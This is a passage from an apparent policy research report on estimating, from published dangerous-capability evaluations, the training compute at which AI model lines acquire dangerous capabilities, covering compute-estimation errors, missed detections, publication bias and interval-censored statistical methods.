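The catch-up estimate is also noisy. Depending on the score chosen, the analysis gave yearly factors from about 2 to about 30,000. A critic argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result because their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The critic withdrew that objection after excluding the two models lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16. The critic still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, but agreed that a yearly factor of 3 was too low for catch-up.

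A single value of g may not suit every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older networks called LSTMs with Transformers, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's description of the experiments, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of the measured progress may come from developers moving to larger scales, where existing methods save more, rather than from new methods. In that case, the compute needed at a fixed scale falls more slowly than the published rates. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used for the smallest model in the invented data.

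Progress can also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. A lower bound could therefore hold for several years and then fall sharply after one discovery, which a constant yearly factor would not capture.

### Errors in the compute figures

Many developers don't publish their training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training compute among the subjects companies disclose least about. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, observed that among companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it allocated compute.

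Outsiders can estimate the figure in two main ways, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of that speed actually achieved, typically 30% to 50%. OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, this comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The other method counts operations from the model's design. For most language models, it uses the approximation

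C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. A model with 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹³ tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI grades its database entries by uncertainty and gives each grade a 90% interval. The table shows how Line 1 changes if both ends move outward by the full margin.

| Epoch AI's grade | Margin of error | Line 1's interval, originally (24.5, 25.5] |
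|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude | (24.0, 26.0] |
| Likely | Factor of 10, or 1 order | (23.5, 26.5] |
| Speculative | Factor of 31, or about 1.5 orders | (23.0, 27.0] |

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The intervals in the table are cautious, since the true interval would be that wide only if the compute estimates for both models had large errors in opposite directions. If the analyst misjudged a developer's chip utilisation in the same way for both models, the whole interval would shift without becoming wider.

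If a developer has disclosed nothing about a model's compute, the analyst can still use an estimated range. The top of the range gives a safe upper bound on T for a positive result, and the bottom gives a safe lower bound for a negative one. Leaving out such models would discard important evidence, such as OpenAI's positive finding on Astra.

Epoch AI also estimates some models' compute from their benchmark scores, but advises against using these estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute. They are unsuitable for estimating T for the same reason. The method assigns more compute to models with higher scores, so the data would partly reproduce the relationship the analyst is trying to measure.

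Regulation may improve compute figures. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act include hardware-based and architecture-based methods for estimating compute. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, estimates must be accurate to within 30%, or about 0.1 orders of magnitude. Errors that small would matter much less than uncertainty about algorithmic progress. But the Act requires developers to notify the Commission, so outside analysts may not see the numbers.

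### Distillation, reinforcement learning and inference compute

Even an accurate figure may leave out compute that contributed to the capability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, and published figures usually cover only the student. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

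Suppose a student model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a dangerous capability, and its teacher was trained with 10²⁶. The safe upper bound on T is the compute for both models, just over 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer without a teacher might not be able to produce the capability with 10²⁴. If the student lacks the capability, the analyst should count only the student's compute. The result suggests that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little even with a teacher's help, but it does not show that a single model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would also lack the capability.

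This rule gives T for a developer starting from nothing. For a developer with access to a capable teacher, the student's 10²⁴ FLOP is the right upper bound. Analysts should record both figures, because a capable teacher may already exist when someone uses the estimate.

Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem. According to Epoch AI, leaving out the stages after pre-training made little difference until about September 2024. New methods of training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, and they scaled up this training quickly. If a developer spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, a figure for pre-training alone is too low by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude.

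Undercounting compute makes the lower bound from a negative result weaker than necessary but still valid. The upper bound from a positive result, however, will be too low, and T may lie above it.

Inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, can substitute for some training compute. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, found in benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. A negative result with a small inference budget therefore bounds T only for users with similar budgets.

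### Too few tests on smaller models

Narrowing an interval requires finding the capability in a smaller model, which lowers the upper end, or ruling it out in a model just below the smallest one that tested positive, which raises the lower end. Both take tests on models below the frontier, but companies mostly publish dangerous-capability results for their newest and most capable models. The first positive result in a line may therefore come from a model far larger than the capability requires. Line 4 in the invented data is the extreme case, because its only tested model has the capability and nothing limits T from below.

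Data on smaller models are also patchier. Epoch AI cautions that these models are less likely to be documented publicly or to meet the criteria for its database. Results at the top of the scale, however, should become more plentiful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that the largest runs probably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts about 165 released models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, about half of them above 10²⁶.

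At that rate of growth, a developer that tests one flagship model a year leaves gaps of about 0.7 orders of magnitude between models, and the older results become more dated in the meantime. Testing several sizes from the same model family at the same time would avoid both problems. Each LLaMA generation that Ho and colleagues used contained four models with a common recipe. If testers applied the same elicitation to all four, any difference in outcome would be easier to attribute to compute, and both ends of the interval would initially be equally up to date.

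## How naive readings bias the estimated threshold

An analyst who treats every published negative as a true absence will, on average, place the threshold compute T too high. Other shortcuts place it too low, so the direction of the overall error depends on which results the analyst uses. To show the sizes of these errors, the examples below use two values that nobody has measured. They assume that T is lognormally distributed across lines of models, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and that the evaluation's sensitivity s is 0.7 unless stated otherwise.

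### Reading negatives as true absence

Suppose testers evaluate one model from each of many lines, all trained with compute C. Let F(C) be the share of lines that have the capability at that scale, which are the lines with T ≤ C. The testers find the capability in a fraction s of those lines and in none of the others, so

reported share of positives = s × F(C)

*Misclassification of current status data* (McKeown and Jewell, 2010) derives a more general version for medical studies that examine each person only once. Its example is a survey in which researchers tested 827 young women in San Francisco for human papilloma virus (HPV).

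A naive analyst takes the reported share for F(C) and looks for the median of T at the scale where half the lines test positive. With s = 0.7, that happens when

0.7 × F(C) = 0.5, so F(C) = 0.714

A cumulative normal distribution reaches 71.4% at 0.566 standard deviations above its mean. One standard deviation is 0.5 orders of magnitude here, so the apparent median is 0.566 × 0.5 = 0.28 orders of magnitude too high, a factor of 1.9. If the true median were 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the analyst would report 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

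The 5th percentile is the scale at which one line in twenty has the capability. The analyst places it where 0.7 × F(C) = 0.05, or F(C) = 0.0714, which is 1.465 standard deviations below the median. The true 5th percentile is 1.645 below, so the estimate is too high by 0.18 standard deviations, or 0.09 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.2. The error is smaller than at the median because raising F from 5% to 7.1% takes much less extra compute than raising it from 50% to 71.4%.

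| Sensitivity s | Error in the 5th percentile | Error in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 orders too high (factor of 1.06) | 0.07 orders too high (factor of 1.2) |
| 0.7 | 0.09 orders too high (factor of 1.2) | 0.28 orders too high (factor of 1.9) |
| 0.5 | 0.18 orders too high (factor of 1.5) | No apparent median |
| 0.3 | 0.34 orders too high (factor of 2.2) | No apparent median |

With s = 0.5, the reported share approaches one half but never passes it, however large the models are. An analyst could conclude that half of all lines will not acquire the capability at any scale. The errors in orders of magnitude also grow in proportion to the spread of T. A standard deviation of one order would double them and square the factors in brackets. At s = 0.7, for example, the median error would be 0.57 orders, a factor of 3.7 instead of 1.9.

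### Taking the first positive as the threshold

Within a single line of models, using the compute of the first model that tests positive as the value of T tends to overestimate T. Suppose successive models lie d orders of magnitude apart. T can fall anywhere between two of them, so the first model with the capability is on average d/2 orders of magnitude above T. Each time testers miss the capability in a model that has it, the overestimate grows by another d.

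When misses are independent, the average number of misses before the first detection is (1 − s)/s. The average overshoot is therefore

d × [1/2 + (1 − s)/s]

For d = 0.5 and s = 0.7, the bias is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.43) = 0.46 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.9. Slightly more than half of it comes from the spacing of the models, and better testing would not remove that part.

| Spacing d between models | Overshoot if s = 1 | Overshoot if s = 0.7 | Overshoot if s = 0.5 |
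|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders | 0.25 orders | 0.46 orders | 0.75 orders |
| 0.7 orders | 0.35 orders | 0.65 orders | 1.05 orders |
| 1 order | 0.50 orders | 0.93 orders | 1.50 orders |

The middle row describes a developer that tests one flagship model a year while training compute grows fivefold annually. With s = 0.7, the training compute of its first model to test positive would overstate the threshold T by a factor of 4.5 on average.

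Cancer trials have the same problem when they date a tumour's growth by the scan that detects it. *Impact of the timing of tumor assessments on median progression-free survival* (Samaille, Moreau Bachelard and colleagues, 2021) examined 97 trials in which the control group received no active cancer drug. For each month later that a trial did its first scan, the recorded median time to disease progression or death was 2.22 months longer. The formula would predict an increase of only about half a month if the intervals between scans also grew by a month and the scans missed nothing. Some of the difference may arise because doctors schedule later scans for slow-growing cancers. The study adjusted for broad categories of tumour but had no data on individual patients.

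### Why misses come in runs

The overshoot formula assumes that each new model gives the testers an independent chance of success, but medical screening suggests otherwise. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that repeating a test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person interpreting it, may not provide an independent observation. *Cost-effectiveness and budget impact analyses of a colorectal cancer screening programme* includes a scenario for a related problem, in which people with one false negative are more likely than average to have another at the next screening.

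AI developers also tend to reuse tests, tools and staff. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for novel chemical and biological weapons since at least 28 May. If an existing test can't draw out a capability in one model, it probably won't in the next.

A negative verdict on one model can also depend on an earlier verdict on another. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, partly because the model's capabilities were broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already cleared. The comparison is reasonable, but if the testers missed the capability in Opus 4.8, the verdict on Sonnet 5 contains the same error, so an analyst should not count the two as independent negatives.

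Suppose half of all lines have a sensitivity of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The average sensitivity is still 0.7, but with models half an order of magnitude apart, the average overshoot rises from 0.46 to 0.53 orders of magnitude, because the extra misses in the second group add more overshoot than the quicker detections in the first group remove.

In an extreme case, a method always works on 70% of lines and never on the rest. The average overshoot in the first group is only 0.25 orders of magnitude. The other lines never produce a positive, so an analyst who studies only lines with a first positive will leave them out and underestimate the error. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a better method arrives after two years, the first positives in those lines will come from models trained with 25 times as much compute as the ones the testers first missed. That alone adds 1.4 orders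 of magnitude to the overshoot, and many lines may appear to become dangerous at once.

### Errors that place the threshold too low

Counting precautions as positives has the opposite effect. Take the earlier example of a laboratory that adds safeguards at about a 5% chance of danger, and suppose its uncertainty about log₁₀ T is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The chance of danger reaches 5% at 0.82 orders below the laboratory's central estimate. If models are half an order apart, the first to receive safeguards will be on average 0.25 orders above that point. If the laboratory's central estimate is right, an analyst who takes this model's compute as T will underestimate T by about 0.57 orders, a factor of 3.7.

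A company can also extend a precaution from one model to the next. Anthropic had already protected earlier models, such as Sonnet 4.6, as a precaution. It then applied the protections for known chemical and biological weapons to Sonnet 5 because that model was broadly more capable than they were. In July, Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 5, "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities". Someone who codes each statement as a positive will seem to have several confirmations, although the company may have made one cautious decision and carried it forward.

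Some precautions turn out to be right. Coding OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement about Astra as positive would have produced the correct upper bound 25 days before the company confirmed the capability. Coding it as negative would have created a false lower bound, so always coding such statements as negative would also be a mistake.

Positives on proxy tasks can cause a larger error. If a test is easier than the harm it represents, a line reaches T_test, its compute threshold for passing the test, before it reaches T. Treating the compute at the first pass as T underestimates T by the gap between the two thresholds, minus any overshoot in detecting the pass. If the real harm needs ten times as much compute as the test, the gap is an order of magnitude, more than twice the average overshoot from first positives at d = 0.5 and s = 0.7. Nobody has measured this gap for biological weapons, and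 it could be very large if there is a manual step that no model can help with.

### Who gets tested, and which results appear

Developers sometimes test less capable models less thoroughly. Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons on Sonnet 5, without expert testers or uplift trials, because the model "does not push the capability frontier". This saves scarce expert time for the models most likely to be dangerous. The company also tested several versions of Sonnet 5, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. But if lighter testing is less sensitive, the results will exaggerate the difference between less capable models and frontier models.

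If two models in the same line both have a capability, the threshold T lies at or below the smaller model's compute. If testers evaluate the smaller model with a sensitivity of 0.4 and the larger with 0.8, the chance of a negative on the smaller and a positive on the larger is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. An analyst who takes both results at face value would then place T between the two models, which is too high. If both evaluations had a sensitivity of 0.8, the chance of this error would be 16%.

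Rising effort adds the most error at the low end of the distribution, where the error from missed detections was smallest. If s is only 0.3 for models near the 5th percentile, the apparent 5th percentile is 0.34 orders of magnitude too high instead of 0.09. A cap has to be below T for every line it governs, so the low end matters more to negotiators than the median.

Testing only frontier models misses any crossing that happened before testing began. Suppose testing begins at the median of T, when half of all lines already have the capability. In those lines, T lies on average 0.40 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.5) below the first model tested. Even with a perfect evaluation, an analyst who took the first positive result as the threshold would overstate T by that amount.

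Academic evaluations have the opposite problem, because they often test models far behind the frontier. *Frontier Lag* measured this gap in 12,668 papers using Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap to the best public model at the time of evaluation was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by 4.07 points a year. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and tested a model scored on the index, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates.

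A negative result on a weak model does not bias the estimate if the analyst records it at that model's compute. But in an estimated 52.5% of abstracts, the conclusions were worded as being about AI in general. A reader who applies such a negative result to a frontier model will raise the lower bound on T by the full difference in compute between that model and the one tested. The papers covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, so the percentage may not hold for dangerous-capability tests.

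Selective publication also biases the estimate. If testers publish every positive but only half of their negatives, positives make up a larger share of published results than of all tests run. With s = 0.7, the apparent median of T is then 0.03 orders of magnitude too low, compared with 0.28 too high if they publish everything. At the median, the effect of the unpublished negatives happens to cancel the effect of the missed detections almost exactly. The two effects don't cancel as well at the 5th percentile, which is 0.07 orders too low.

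Withholding positives does more harm. If testers publish every negative but only half of their positives, the apparent median is 0.83 orders of magnitude too high, a factor of nearly 7. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest giving details of a chemical or biological test to an independent third party when those details could help an attacker. The third party would contribute a statement to the public report, so an analyst could use the outcome without seeing the sensitive material.

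McCaslin and colleagues also describe the practice of reporting results only for models with safeguards already in place, which can hide positives even when no test is withheld. When such a model fails, it may simply have refused to answer. The negative result then applies to the safeguarded product, and an analyst who reads it as a negative about the underlying capability will set a false lower bound on T.

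### How testing falls behind capability

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests cover some levels of danger better than others. They place all dangers on one scale of severity. A model has a true level y, and it automatically fails any test for a higher level. Testers detect levels at or below y at a rate of k per unit of severity and report the highest level they find, ŷ. The probability that they find nothing above a level x is

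P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp[−k(y − x)]

On average, the highest level found is about 1/k below the true one. Doubling the detection rate halves this error.

Bova and colleagues give an example in which severity runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and models advance by one unit per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. After a model crosses the threshold, testers take an average of 0.5 steps to notice with the better tests and 1.5 steps with the weaker ones. If one unit of severity took half an order of magnitude of compute, these delays would raise the apparent threshold by 0.25 and 0.75 orders of magnitude.

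The weaker tests also have a chance of just under 10% of missing the crossing completely. Bova and colleagues then let the detection rate fall to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. The chance of a complete miss rises to

exp[−(0.5 × 1) − (0.1 × 4)] = 41%

The average delay, however, falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because it counts only the crossings that testers notice. An analyst who judged the tests by that delay would think they had improved. If the threshold lies above the point where testing thins out, both sets of tests have a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing entirely.

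Concentrating tests on severe dangers doesn't solve the problem. When Bova and colleagues moved most of the testing above level 6, leaving little testing just above the threshold, the average delay grew by about one step. They recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They expect commercial competition to make this harder, because it leaves less time to run tests and build new ones.

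Bova and colleagues' model assumes that results on old tests persist from one AI model to the next, so only tests for newly reached levels add information. This makes it fit runs of related misses better than the overshoot formula. But Bova and colleagues invented its detection rates and have not fitted it to real evaluations. They also assume no false positives. They note that detection can become easier as a model masters a skill. For example, if models are half an order of magnitude apart and sensitivity is 0.5 for the first capable model and 0.9 for every later one, the average overshoot is 0.53 orders, compared with 0.75 if sensitivity stays at 0.5.

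### When the errors cancel

False positives change the formula for the reported share. Let f be the probability that an analyst records a positive for a model without the capability, whether because of a precaution, an easy proxy or a marking error. McKeown and Jewell's general formula then becomes

reported share = s × F(C) + f × [1 − F(C)]

The reported share equals the true share when F(C) = f/(f + 1 − s). False positives outnumber misses at smaller scales, which makes the estimate of T too low, while at larger scales the excess of misses makes it too high. In the HPV study, McKeown and Jewell assumed a sensitivity (s) of 0.73 and a false-positive rate (f) of 0.1, so the two errors cancelled out where 27% of the women had been infected.

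With s = 0.7, the apparent median of T is too high unless f exceeds 30%. False positives affect the 5th percentile much more. They outnumber misses there once f exceeds about 1.6%, because 19 in 20 lines lack the capability. At f = 5%, the reported share never falls below 5%, so the apparent 5th percentile has no lower limit. The calculation assumes the same f at every scale, but real false positives are probably rarer in very small models, which fail even easy proxies.

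Errors that partly cancel can also be harder to notice. In *Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints*, Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2024) simulated cancer patients whose true median time to progression or death was 34.2 months. Missing half of the progressions raised the apparent median by 13 months, and wrongly recording progression in a fifth of the patients who had none lowered it by 6.4 months. Together, the errors raised it by 4.8 months. A standard statistical test distinguished the distorted data from the true data in 88% of simulations with missed progressions alone, but in only 16% with both errors.

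For hacking, the net bias is probably upward if the analyst counts only working exploits as positives. A false exploit is easy to expose, so f is close to zero. Missed detections, wide gaps between models and light testing of smaller models all push the estimate up. Unpublished negatives could partly offset this bias, but they don't affect an estimate based on first positives.

The direction of the bias is unclear for biological and chemical weapons. Many apparent positives are precautions or passes on proxy tests, and even a small share of errors among them can reverse the bias at the low percentiles that matter most for a cap. If the analyst excludes those results, the upward errors return, but so few confirmed positives remain that the estimate depends mostly on negatives.

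The table gives the separate effect of each error. All sizes are from the examples above and would change with other assumptions.

| Error | Effect on the estimate of T | Size in the examples | Effect on a cap based on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading negatives as true absence | Too high | 0.28 orders at the median, 0.09 at the 5th percentile | Too loose |
| Taking the first positive as T | Too high | 0.46 orders | Too loose |
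| Repeating a test that cannot find the capability | Too high | 1.4 orders or more after two years | Too loose until the test changes |
| Counting precautions as positives | Too low | 0.57 orders | Stricter than necessary |
| Counting passes on easy proxy tests as real danger | Too low | The distance between T_test and T, which nobody has measured | Stricter than necessary, perhaps by a wide margin |
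| Testing smaller models less thoroughly | Too high | 0.34 orders at the 5th percentile if s is 0.3 there | Too loose for the lines that become dangerous earliest |
| Testing only frontier models | Too high | 0.40 orders in lines that had already crossed | Too loose |
| Applying negatives on weak models to the frontier | Too high | The difference in compute between the models | Too loose |
| Leaving half of the negatives unpublished | Lower than with full publication | Moves the median from 0.28 orders too high to 0.03 too low | Stricter, which may offset missed detections |
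| Leaving half of the positives unpublished | Too high | 0.83 orders at the median, including missed detections | Much too loose |
| Reading refusals by safeguarded models as inability | Too high | Depends on how often the safeguards block the test | Too loose if a developer can remove the safeguards |

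## Statistical methods for censored results with missed detections

Statistical methods can correct several of these errors by using all the intervals at once. Each method estimates F(C), the share of lines whose threshold compute T is at or below C. The methods differ in their assumptions about the shape of F and the evaluation's sensitivity s. With few lines, those assumptions can affect the estimate more than the data do.

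### The likelihood of a set of intervals

The likelihood of a candidate F is the probability of getting the reported results if F were correct. Suppose first that the testers never miss the capability. A line whose interval is (L, U] then contributes F(U) − F(L), the probability that its threshold lies in that interval. A line with only a negative result at L contributes 1 − F(L), and one with only a positive result at U contributes F(U). If the lines are independent, the likelihood is the product of their contributions.

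In the invented data set from the section on coding rules, indeterminate results give no information, so Line 6 drops out. The other five lines have the likelihood

[F(25.5) − F(24.5)] × [F(26.0) − F(25.0)] × [1 − F(25.5)] × F(25.0) × [1 − F(26.0)]

The maximum likelihood estimate is the F that maximizes this product. F(24.5) appears only with a minus sign, so the product is largest when F(24.5) is zero. The factors that contain F(25.5) are then F(25.5) × [1 − F(25.5)], which is largest at F(25.5) = 1/2. The other three factors, F(25.0), F(26.0) − F(25.0) and 1 − F(26.0), add up to 1, so their product is largest when each equals 1/3. The estimate of F is therefore 1/3 at 25.0, 1/2 at 25.5 and 2/3 at 26.0. The estimated median of T is 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵.

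### Turnbull's estimator

Most data sets are too complicated to solve this way. *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data* (Turnbull, 1976) gives a general method that makes no assumption about the shape of F. Turnbull showed that the best F rises only inside certain intervals. Each runs from the lower end of one observation to the upper end of the same or another observation, with no other endpoint in between. The invented data have four such intervals: (24.5, 25.0], (25.0, 25.5], (25.5, 26.0] and everything above 26.0.

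The method starts by giving each interval an equal share of the probability, here 1/4. For each line, it then divides one unit among the intervals where that line's threshold could lie, in proportion to their current shares, and averages the results over the lines to get the new shares. After one round, the shares are 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. After two, they are 0.32, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.32. They converge to 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the same answer as before.

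The likelihood doesn't depend on how F rises within an interval, so Turnbull's estimator leaves the curve undefined there. In the invented data, the 5th percentile of T could be anywhere between 24.5 and 25.0. A third of the probability lies above 26.0, with no upper limit.

Turnbull's method assumes that the interval gives no information about T except that T lies inside it. *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (Toloba, Langohr and Gómez Melis, 2026) describes how an HIV trial could violate this assumption. If doctors brought forward a patient's next visit because the last measurement was close to the danger level, the timing of the visits would carry information. An AI developer would cause the same problem by testing its next model sooner because the last one came close to showing the dangerous capability.

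Turnbull also allows for truncation, where some observations would never have reached the analyst. Suppose Line 4's developer publishes only positive results, so nobody would have heard of the line if its model had failed the test. Turnbull divides each observation's contribution by the probability that it could have appeared in the data. For Line 4, that gives F(25.0)/F(25.0) = 1, so the line provides no information. The estimate of F(25.0) then falls from 1/3 to zero, while F(25.5) and F(26.0) both become 1/2.

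*Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (Korley, 2025) tested Turnbull's method on simulated patients. The method recovered the true curve more accurately than a standard parametric model, but the smallest simulated data set had 50 patients, ten times the number of informative lines here.

### Adding missed detections

Missed detections change these contributions. A line that tests negative at L and positive at U may have acquired the capability in between, in which case the testers only had to find it once, with probability s. Or it may already have had the capability at L, in which case they missed it once and then found it, with probability (1 − s) × s. Adding the two cases gives

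s × [F(U) − F(L)] + s × (1 − s) × F(L) = s × [F(U) − s × F(L)]

A single negative result at compute C contributes 1 − s × F(C) to the likelihood, and a single positive contributes s × F(C), where s is the probability that an evaluation detects the capability when it is present and F(C) is the probability that the capability threshold is at or below C. These formulas assume that misses are independent and that there are no false positives.

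With s = 0.7, the maximum-likelihood estimate of F from the invented data is about 0.68 at 25.0, 0.71 at 25.5 and 0.95 at 26.0. The median falls from 25.5 to somewhere between 24.5 and 25.0 (3.2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP). The estimate changes most at the low end, where F(25.0) doubles.

The last two rows of the table show that the alternative codings of indeterminate results also change the intervals for Lines 2 and 6.

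| Treatment of the invented data | F(25.0) | F(25.5) | F(26.0) | Median (log₁₀ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate results give no information, s = 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 25.5 |
| Indeterminate results give no information, s = 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.95 | Between 24.5 and 25.0 |
| Indeterminate results count as positive, s = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Between 25.0 and 25.5 |
| Indeterminate results count as negative, s = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Between 25.5 and 26.0 |

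Counting the two indeterminate results as positives or as negatives changes only F(25.5), the share at the scale where both occurred. An analyst could avoid this choice by estimating how often laboratories say "cannot rule out" about capable models and about incapable ones. If the two rates are equal, the statement carries no information, as in the default coding. If laboratories say it more often about capable models, it counts as a weak positive.

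### Correcting the share of positives

When each line has only one test, a simpler method from McKeown and Jewell corrects the share of positives at each scale in three steps. Suppose testers evaluate ten lines at each of four scales and find the capability in one line at 24.5, four at 25.0, three at 25.5 and eight at 26.0.

1. F cannot fall as compute rises, so the analyst averages neighbouring shares that are in the wrong order. The shares 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.1, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.8.
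2. On average, the testers can't find the capability in more than a fraction s of lines. With s = 0.7, the analyst lowers the last share to 0.7.
3. Dividing by s gives the estimate of F, which is 0.14, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

If the test also has a false-positive rate f, the analyst raises any share below f to f in the second step, then subtracts f from each share and divides the result by s − f in the third.

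McKeown and Jewell tried the correction on 1,000 simulated data sets of 500 people each, using a test with false-positive and false-negative rates of 20%. At a point where the true share was 75%, the uncorrected method gave 66% on average and the corrected one 77%. At another, where the true share was 18%, the uncorrected method gave 31% on average and the corrected one 18%. The corrected estimates varied more between data sets, with standard deviations of 8 or 9 percentage points in these two cases instead of 5 or 6.

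Correcting for test errors that didn't occur distorted the estimates as much as ignoring real errors. When the simulated test was perfect, the corrected method estimated a true 18% as 2% and a true 75% as 92%. An analyst who assumes too low a sensitivity would therefore overestimate how many lines have the capability.

A constant s may also be wrong, because new capabilities are probably the hardest to detect. McKeown and Jewell simulated tests that erred only within a certain time before or after the true event. The constant-rate correction beat the uncorrected method only when a large majority of people were tested within that window, and then only slightly. They reduced the bias by simulating data from a first estimate, measuring the method's error on those data, and subtracting that error from the estimate.

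With this kind of data, statistical errors shrink with the cube root of the sample size instead of the usual square root, so halving the error takes eight times as many lines instead of four. In the HPV survey of 827 women, McKeown and Jewell estimated that 61% had been infected by age 15.3. The narrowest 95% interval was 47% to 75% and the widest was 31% to 91%, depending on a technical setting in the calculation.

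### Why one test per model cannot reveal the sensitivity

Every method so far needs a value for s from outside the data. If each line has one test, the testers observe only the reported share, s × F(C). A reported share of 35% could mean that half of the lines have the capability and the testers find it in 70% of those, or that 70% have it and the testers find it in half of those. Testing more lines would make the estimate of the reported share more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

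The invented data contain slightly more information because two lines have a negative followed by a positive, but still very little. The table shows the best-fitting F for several values of s, and the last column compares how well each fits. Indeterminate results contribute no information.

| Assumed s | F(25.0) | F(25.5) | F(26.0) | Likelihood relative to s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
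| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The best fit is at a sensitivity of s = 0.5, where every line had the capability by 10²⁵ FLOP. In that case, three of the six tests on models at or above that scale found the capability and three missed it, and only the negative at 24.5 (log₁₀ FLOP) was a true absence. A perfect evaluation fits almost as well, with a likelihood lower by a factor of only 1.7. The data are therefore compatible both with the perfect-evaluation median of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and with all five lines having the capability at less than a third of that compute.

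### Repeated tests and positive controls

Ecologists face the same problem when they survey a pond for toads and hear none. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, solved it with repeated visits. If observers hear toads at a site on some visits but not others, the toads must be present, so ecologists can use the silent visits to estimate how often observers miss them. From that rate, they can estimate how many of the sites where nobody heard a toad probably have some.

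If K independent teams test the same AI model, the probability that none of them finds the capability is

F(C) × (1 − s)ᴷ + [1 − F(C)]

Suppose two teams each test the same 20 models, all trained at the same scale and each from a different line. Both teams find the capability in seven models, each team alone finds it in three more, and neither finds it in the remaining seven. Each team finds it in ten models, so either team using only its own results would estimate F at 0.5. But the second team found it in only seven of the first team's ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for s. Two teams with that sensitivity would together find the capability in 91% of capable models. They found it in 13 of 20, or 65%, so F is about 0.65/0.91 = 0.71. The standard error is about 0.13, so the estimate is still very uncertain even with 20 models tested twice.

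MacKenzie and colleagues got similar precision from field data on toads. Volunteers visited 29 wetland sites in Maryland after sundown, an average of about nine times each, and listened for three minutes per visit. They heard American toads at 34% of the sites, but the model's estimate of the share where toads lived was 49%, with a standard error of 13 percentage points.

In simulations with 20 to 60 sites, the method worked reasonably well with five visits if observers detected the species on at least 30% of visits to occupied sites. With two visits, they had to detect it at least half of the time. When detection was rarer, the estimated share of occupied sites often reached 100%, and the calculated standard error became very small. The same problem appears in the invented data at s = 0.5, where the estimated share is 100% at every scale from 25.0 up. An analyst should not take a small standard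 error as evidence that such an estimate is reliable.

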